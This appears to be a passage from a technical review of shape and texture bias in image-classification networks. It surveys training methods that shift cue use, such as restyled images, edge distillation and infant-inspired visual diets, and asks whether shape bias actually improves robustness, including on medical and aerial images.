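CLIP's use of cues also changes during training. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed one ViT-B/16 through 65 epochs, or rounds of training. It relied on texture most in the early epochs, then gradually shifted towards shape. The design stayed the same, so the change must have come from training. But the test allowed only the shape label or the texture label, so it could not show how often the network would otherwise have given another answer.

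Language can also guide a network that learns from ordinary labels. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, tested a method that uses a language model to judge how similar the descriptions of the classes are. During training, a penalty encourages the image network to give similar features to pictures whose descriptions are similar:

L_align = (1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖².

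Here N is the number of pictures in a batch, S_v lists the similarities between their visual features, and S_l lists those between their descriptions. If the descriptions of a tabby and a lynx have a similarity of 0.8 and the visual features only 0.3, the penalty pushes the features closer together. The language model is used only during training, so the network's design stays the same. On cue-conflict images, the guided networks shifted markedly towards shape. A second method, which inserts part of a language model into the network, had a similar effect but also changed the design.

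### Learning from edges and blurred pictures

A network can also learn from another network that has seen different pictures. *The Shape of Events* used a teacher trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness and so captures edges more reliably than surfaces. The student, a ResNet-34, saw ordinary photographs and learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's predictions:

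L = (1 − α) L_label + α T² L_teacher.

L_label is the usual error, and L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The temperature T evens out the probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher rated as more likely. With α at 0.2 and T at 3, L_label has a weight of 0.8 and L_teacher has a weight of 1.8.

The student had a shape bias of 0.375, compared with 0.212 for an ordinary ResNet-34, but it still favoured texture. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%. A second student, whose teacher was trained on computer-drawn edges, reached a shape bias of only 0.270 but did about as well on sketches as the first. Shape bias also rose in four other convolutional networks, including one with 31-by-31 filters, so the method probably does not depend on a quirk of ResNet-34.

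In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalised a ResNet-18 when its early layers responded differently to a picture and a blurred copy. Average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures rose by only 0.3 points; it improved on blur and fell on noise. A second penalty, which pulled together the features of pictures in the same class, added 0.8 points. In the same comparison, a modified convolutional layer added two points. They did not measure shape bias, so the claim that their methods promote it remains a hypothesis.

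Imitating infant vision has raised networks' shape bias almost as much as training on restyled pictures did. Babies see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images at first, while networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues used measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 to decide how much to degrade the training pictures at each stage. They reduced the blur and added colour as the simulated age increased.

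To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, they split each picture into wave patterns of different widths and deleted every pattern whose power fell below a threshold:

T_t = P_max β (1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the power of the strongest pattern, and C_t is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the initial threshold, and λ sets how quickly it falls. If β is 0.0001 and C_t is 0.5 at an age below λ, the procedure removes every pattern whose power is less than 1/20,000 of P_max. Strong patterns tend to carry the main outlines, and many weak ones carry surface detail.

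Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million photographs. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. The mildest of three developmental schedules raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%. A stronger schedule reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the strongest reached 0.90. Shape bias also rose substantially in eight other designs, including transformers.

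Contrast mattered more than blur. Training with only the contrast changes gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for only the blur. When the researchers shuffled the same degrees of degradation in time, the network gave fewer shape answers than it did with the natural order. So the order of training can affect cue use even when the design and the range of distortions stay the same. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applied a similar idea to videos, adding the smooth continuity of an infant's view, and reported better resistance to corruption.

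Lu and colleagues also tested networks on pictures of scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape, which a viewer can recognise only from the overall arrangement. This test doesn't pit shape against texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on restyled pictures did so in 14.3%. Accuracy was 16.4% with the mildest developmental schedule and 36.2% with the strongest. Training can therefore make a convolutional network more sensitive to arrangement, but a high shape bias doesn't reliably indicate how much more sensitive it has become.

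### Changing the cue with a prompt

Training does not completely determine which cue a network follows. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures by passing an image network's output to a language model. Most of these models favoured shape on cue-conflict images, though less strongly than people did.

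Changing only the wording of the question moved shape bias between 49% and 72% in one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, with little effect on accuracy. Moving the models towards texture was generally easier than moving them towards shape. An automatic search found some of the prompts by scoring them on the test images, so the range might be narrower on new images.

The weights and the design stayed the same throughout, so the image network must have passed on information about both shape and texture. A single shape-bias score for such a model describes its response to only one question. Instructions also affect people's answers. In Geirhos and colleagues' original experiment, people's shape bias fell from 96% to about 70% when they were told to go by texture.

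### What the design rules out

Better training has not helped every convolutional network equally. In Burgert and colleagues' test of local shape, ConvMixer, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 did much worse than a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe, although their own recipes were also modern. Small size does not fully explain the gap, because while MobileNetV3 has only 5.4 million weights, the EfficientNet tested has 30 million, more than ResNet-50. Some feature of their design may limit what training can achieve.

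The comparison does not prove this, because the networks were already trained and their training recipes differed. Some modern recipes also involve cutting rectangles out of the training pictures, which may prepare a network for shuffled tiles without making it better at recognising shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet systematically separated the effects of design and training on their results.

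BagNet is the clearest case of a limit that comes from design. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet. The table shows each network's top-5 accuracy when it was trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Restyled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
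| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Restricting the network to 33-pixel patches lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points on ordinary photographs and by 30 points on restyled ones. BagNet scores each patch separately and averages the results, so no training could close that gap by teaching it how an ear relates to a distant tail. It still classified nearly half of the restyled pictures correctly, so local shape must survive much of the restyling.

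ResNet-50 does not have this limit, because its receptive field covers the whole picture. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found that two different designs trained on the same pictures made more similar mistakes than two copies of one design trained separately on ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet. But ResNet-50's mistakes resembled those of a vision transformer more than those of BagNet with 9-pixel patches. The training pictures mattered most among flexible networks, and design mattered more when it prevented a network from using a strategy.

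Design can also shift a network's preference without ruling out any cue. Piper and colleagues' artificial retina and visual cortex raised ResNet-50's shape bias by 30 points without changing the training photographs, more than most single changes in training have achieved. Kayyam is right that design influences cue use, but wrong that better data cannot change it. For networks that can take in the whole picture, training has produced the larger changes, raising shape bias from 22% to 81% with restyled pictures and from 34% to 90% with the infant schedule.

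It is less certain how far training can move a convolutional network towards using global shape. Hermann and colleagues' networks learned to name large letters made of small ones, but only the large letters predicted the labels. With ordinary labels, the best of Lu and colleagues' ResNet-50s still missed nearly two thirds of the hidden shapes. Researchers could find out how much of the remaining difficulty comes from convolution by training a convolutional network and a transformer on the same captioned pictures, with a recipe tuned for each, and giving both the anagram test.

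## Whether greater use of shape makes classifiers more reliable

Training, and to a lesser extent design, can make a network classify images by shape more often. This helps only if the network then makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar images, and most of the remedies are based on the assumption that it will.

### What restyled training achieved

The assumption that greater use of shape makes classifiers more reliable goes back to an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They distorted photographs with noise, lower contrast and several kinds of filtering, then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained only on pictures restyled so that texture no longer indicated the class. Although the second network had not been trained on any of the distortions, it approached human accuracy and did better than the first on all of them except blur, perhaps because it had come to depend on sharp edges.

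They also reported results on ImageNet-C. The table gives errors relative to AlexNet's (100), so lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | All 15 corruptions | Noise | Blur | Accuracy on clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.7 | 81 | 80 | 76.1% |
| Restyled pictures | 77.3 | 72 | 86 | 60.2% |
| Both | 69.3 | 67 | 75 | 74.6% |
| Both, then ordinary photographs again | 73.8 | 77 | 78 | 76.7% |

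Training on both kinds of picture reduced errors on 13 of the 15 corruptions, a useful gain. But the network trained on restyled pictures alone, which had the highest shape bias, 81%, did slightly worse overall than the ordinary one. The best network in the table has a shape bias of only about 35%. The pattern was the same for locating objects in photographs. On one standard test, the ordinary network scored 70.7, the restyled-only network 70.6 and the network trained on both 74.0.

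Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, retested these networks on 19 kinds of corruption. The restyled-only network got 39.8% of corrupted pictures right, against 41.1% for the ordinary network. It started from a lower accuracy on clean pictures and degraded more gently, keeping 66% of that accuracy, while the network trained on both kept 63% and the ordinary one 54%. But anyone who has to use a classifier will care more about how many corrupted pictures it gets right than about how gently it degrades.

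### Separating restyling from shape

Restyling the training images makes surface textures useless as evidence, which pushes the network towards shape. It also shows the network a much wider variety of appearances, which might make it more tolerant of corruptions whatever cue it uses. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*

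They needed pictures with shape but no variety of style, so they used an edge detector to turn photographs into white lines on black. They also applied random styles to these edge maps, and blended the restyled edge maps half and half with the original photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on each kind of picture, using 20 ImageNet classes, then continued training with ordinary photographs included. All the networks reached about 87% clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't explain the differences between them. The middle columns show the number of answers on 100 cue-conflict images.

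| Training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Restyled photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Restyled edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then restyled photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Restyled edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly worse on corrupted images. Adding random styles to the same edge maps gained almost ten points. The most reliable network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the ordinary one. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles make the network more reliable, provided the pictures still look roughly like photographs, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as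 well as styles taken from paintings.

The pattern held for three other networks and for a larger set of 200 classes. With the 200 classes, adding edge maps to training on restyled images raised the number of shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, while accuracy on corrupted images fell from 52.4% to 47.7%.

However, the ranking by shape use depends on the score. Mummadi and colleagues counted shape answers, whereas the usual ratio divides shape answers by shape and texture answers combined. By that ratio, the network trained on restyled photographs has the highest shape bias in the table, 34 / (34 + 2) or 94%, and the edge-map network has only 75%. Someone who thinks that avoiding texture matters most could therefore count the restyled network as a success. The blended network would be harder for them to explain, because it did best with a ratio of 63%. A second test also supports the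 original ranking. On pictures cut into 16 pieces and shuffled, the edge-map network was right 28% of the time and the restyled network 36%, as expected if the edge-map network depended more on intact shape.

The edge maps are a more serious limitation. Their thin white lines look nothing like a photograph, and a network that learns to rely on them may be learning the kind of detail that noise and blur destroy. In the later stage of training, the edge maps were also given only a hundredth of the weight of the photographs, because a greater weight reduced clean accuracy. The experiment shows that answering by shape more often is not enough to make a network reliable, but it leaves open whether some other way of using shape would help.

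Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network's filters already pick up much of what it needs to classify corrupted pictures. They froze the filters and retrained only the numbers that rescale and shift each map of responses after normalisation, using pictures with one kind of corruption at a time. Accuracy rose from 43.0% to 77.3% on blurred pictures and from 66.6% to 81.0% on frosted ones. Retraining on restyled pictures instead raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. The method is of limited use as a defence because the designer has to know the corruption in advance. But the findings fit the results of refitting the last layer, which also showed that a network had useful features it gave little weight.

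### Forty-eight versions of one network

Gavrikov and Keuper asked whether shape bias predicts reliability across many kinds of training. They collected 48 networks that all used the ResNet-50 design and were trained without outside pictures, and tested them on the same computers with the same image preparation. Using the same preparation matters because they found that some published scores came from incompatible preparation. Their attack was mild, changing each pixel by at most half a brightness level out of 255.

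| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Clean | Under corruption | Renditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern recipe | 0.17 | 80.3% | 50.0% | 41.6% | 39.9% |
| Standard | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial, small perturbations | 0.45 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 41.0% | 66.4% |
| Added noise | 0.51 | 67.2% | 44.4% | 36.6% | 48.3% |
| Two methods of heavy distortion combined | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
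| Adversarial, large perturbations | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
| Restyled pictures only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 12.3% |

Two networks with nearly the same shape bias, 0.51 and 0.52, differ by 15 points in accuracy on corrupted images. The modern training recipe slightly lowered shape bias and improved every kind of accuracy in the table. The network with the highest shape bias was the easiest to attack. The only consistent pattern across all 48 networks was that clean accuracy fell as shape bias rose.

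Some links between shape bias and accuracy did appear within groups of networks. Among adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack and on drawings and renditions peaked at a shape bias of about 0.5. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on renditions, sketches and restyled pictures, which makes sense because such pictures lack the surfaces of the original objects. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found a similar split in networks trained with different distortions. As shape bias rose, accuracy usually improved on changes of style and fell on noise, so the paper advises against pursuing shape bias as a route to reliability.

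In the adversarially trained networks, shape bias and reliability may also rise together without one causing the other. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training makes a network's filters smoother, and that smooth filters block noise in individual pixels. Smooth filters presumably also remove some fine texture, leaving the network to rely more on shape. If so, adversarial training causes both the shape bias and the protection against noise, and increasing shape bias by another method would not necessarily provide the same protection.

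Gavrikov and Keuper also filtered photographs until only the finest detail remained, leaving pictures that people can hardly recognise. Networks that could classify some of these pictures tended to do better on every kind of test except adversarial attacks. Even the best network recognised only 9% of the pictures on average, and Gavrikov and Keuper worry that such detail might be a quirk of the datasets. Still, the result does not support the idea that fine detail is simply a distraction to remove.

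These are correlations among networks that had already been trained, and the adversarially trained ones shared nearly all their settings. The most important weakness is the shape-bias score, a ratio that ignores how many shapes a network recognises. It could fail to predict reliability even if recognising shapes helped a great deal. Kim and colleagues' separate shape scores suggest this. Among four ResNet-50s, the score was highest for one trained with a modern recipe, followed by one trained on restyled and ordinary pictures, the standard one and a strongly adversarial one. Gavrikov and Keuper's accuracies under corruption for comparable networks follow the same order, at about 50%, 47%, 41% and 29%. Four networks are too few to prove much, and a better network may simply recognise everything better, including texture. But the failure of shape bias to predict reliability doesn't prove that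 shape is useless.

### Which cue survives which disturbance

Averages over many corruptions can hide opposite effects. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, examined each corruption separately. They chose 64 kinds of animal and 64 kinds of artifact from ImageNet, so that neither group would dominate training, and used ResNet-50 throughout.

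One comparison converted half of the training pictures into edge drawings or maps that suppress repeated patterns for one network, and into shuffled pieces of the photograph for another. A second comparison used milder distortions. For one network, it altered colours and brightness, which leaves outlines intact. For another, it shifted, slanted and rotated the pictures, which disturbs shape more than surfaces. The table shows accuracy on corrupted pictures.

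| Training emphasis | Noise | Blur | Weather | Elastic bending | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, from edge drawings | 30.0% | 42.2% | 54.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| Texture, from shuffled pieces | 20.1% | 44.9% | 44.6% | 60.5% | 41.3% |
| Shape, from colour changes | 52.0% | 48.7% | 62.4% | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| Texture, from shifts and rotations | 40.4% | 59.2% | 58.2% | 69.6% | 55.4% |
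| Both kinds of distortion | 55.8% | 58.0% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The networks pushed towards shape did better on average, mainly because they handled noise and weather better. But those pushed towards texture did better on every kind of blur and on elastic bending, both of which damage outlines. These results undermine the simple explanation that shape survives any change to an image, though it may survive some, such as rain.

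The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cue any better than restyling did, because the two networks were also trained on different pictures. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that blurred and bent pictures may resemble the second network's training pictures more closely than the first's. A network trained on many rotated objects might tolerate bending without relying on texture.

Qiu and colleagues' remedy is to let the network choose. Their design, STAR, has one shared set of early layers and three heads, which specialise in shape, in texture and in both together. A further small component examines each picture and sets weights α, β and γ for the heads' predictions:

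ŷ = α · H_shape + β · H_texture + γ · H_both.

Suppose the heads give a blurred photograph of a zebra "zebra" scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the combined score is 0.06 + 0.45 + 0.18 = 0.69, and the texture head's score of 0.9 keeps the answer correct. The trained weights worked roughly as intended, with the texture head weighted most heavily on blurred pictures (0.453 on average) and the shape head on coarsely pixelated ones (0.503).

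STAR averaged 57.2% accuracy across tests of corruption, attack, changed style and new photographs, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A control version with three identical heads reached 55.7%, so matching the cue to the disturbance, though a sensible idea, has so far added only 1.5 points. Much of the rest of the gain came from single-step attacks, which are a lenient test.

### Where surface and colour are the right evidence

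The same study shows that the better cue also depends on the object. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on shape pictures alone or shuffled pieces alone. Shape gave higher accuracy for artifacts (71% against 62%), but shuffled pieces did better for animals (74% against 69%). Under corruption, shape was still better for artifacts (34% against 19%) and slightly worse for animals (25% against 28%). The largest pieces were a sixteenth of the picture, big enough to contain an eye or a beak, so "texture" here includes some local shape. Even so, form defines artifacts such as chairs more than it defines animals such as tabby cats.

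Zebras and horses, one of Qiu and colleagues' examples, show what a classifier would lose by using only shape. Suppose the two animals have indistinguishable outlines and a test contains equal numbers of each. A shape-only classifier can only guess, so it gets 50% right. Another classifier answers "zebra" whenever it detects stripes, which it does in 95% of zebra pictures and 1% of horse pictures. It gets 95% of the zebras and 99% of the horses right, or 97% overall. If blur hides the stripes so that it detects them in only 40% of the zebras, its accuracy drops to 69.5%, which makes it look very unreliable. But it is still well ahead of the shape-only classifier, whose accuracy stays at 50% because it was already guessing.

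The outline classifier is more accurate only when surface patterns are misleading, for example if someone has painted stripes on most of the horses. Cue-conflict images deliberately create that situation, so they are a poor guide to which cue a network should use in a game reserve.

Outside everyday photographs, the case for shape is weaker still. Burgert and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50s on five collections of aerial and satellite images and five of medical ones, then removed one cue at a time. Because the collections have different numbers of classes, they rescaled each result so that guessing scores 0 and the original accuracy scores 1:

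relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

With ten classes, for instance, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.5.

Smoothing away texture substantially reduced performance on all five aerial image collections, and removing colour also hurt. A network trained to ignore surface appearance would lose most of what defines a field or a housing estate seen from above. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet reduced these losses, in some cases by up to 20%, so what a network learns from everyday objects carries over to aerial images.

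The medical results varied more. Removing colour seriously lowered accuracy in most of the collections, though not for chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture lowered accuracy moderately for tissue slides and blood cells and made little difference for photographs of skin and of the retina. The retinal result is less informative because that network was right only 57.5% of the time on unaltered images.

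Burgert and colleagues' results show which features the networks relied on, but networks do not always rely on the features they should. A network that relies on colour could fail when moved between two hospitals that stain their tissue slides differently. Replacing colour with shape would be a mistake, though, if the diagnosis depends on the colour of a cell. Varying the stain in the training images would address the problem more directly.

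The evidence that doctors and networks use to classify skin lesions is hard to separate into individual cues. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary, a 2022 paper on lesion classification by Lucieri and colleagues cautions that the combination of cues is essential in medical images and that pushing a network towards shape may be counterproductive. Gavrikov and Keuper raise the same doubt about melanoma, since the theoretical reasons for preferring shape concern object recognition. A classifier given only a mole's border would have to give the same answer for two moles that differed only in colour or internal pattern.
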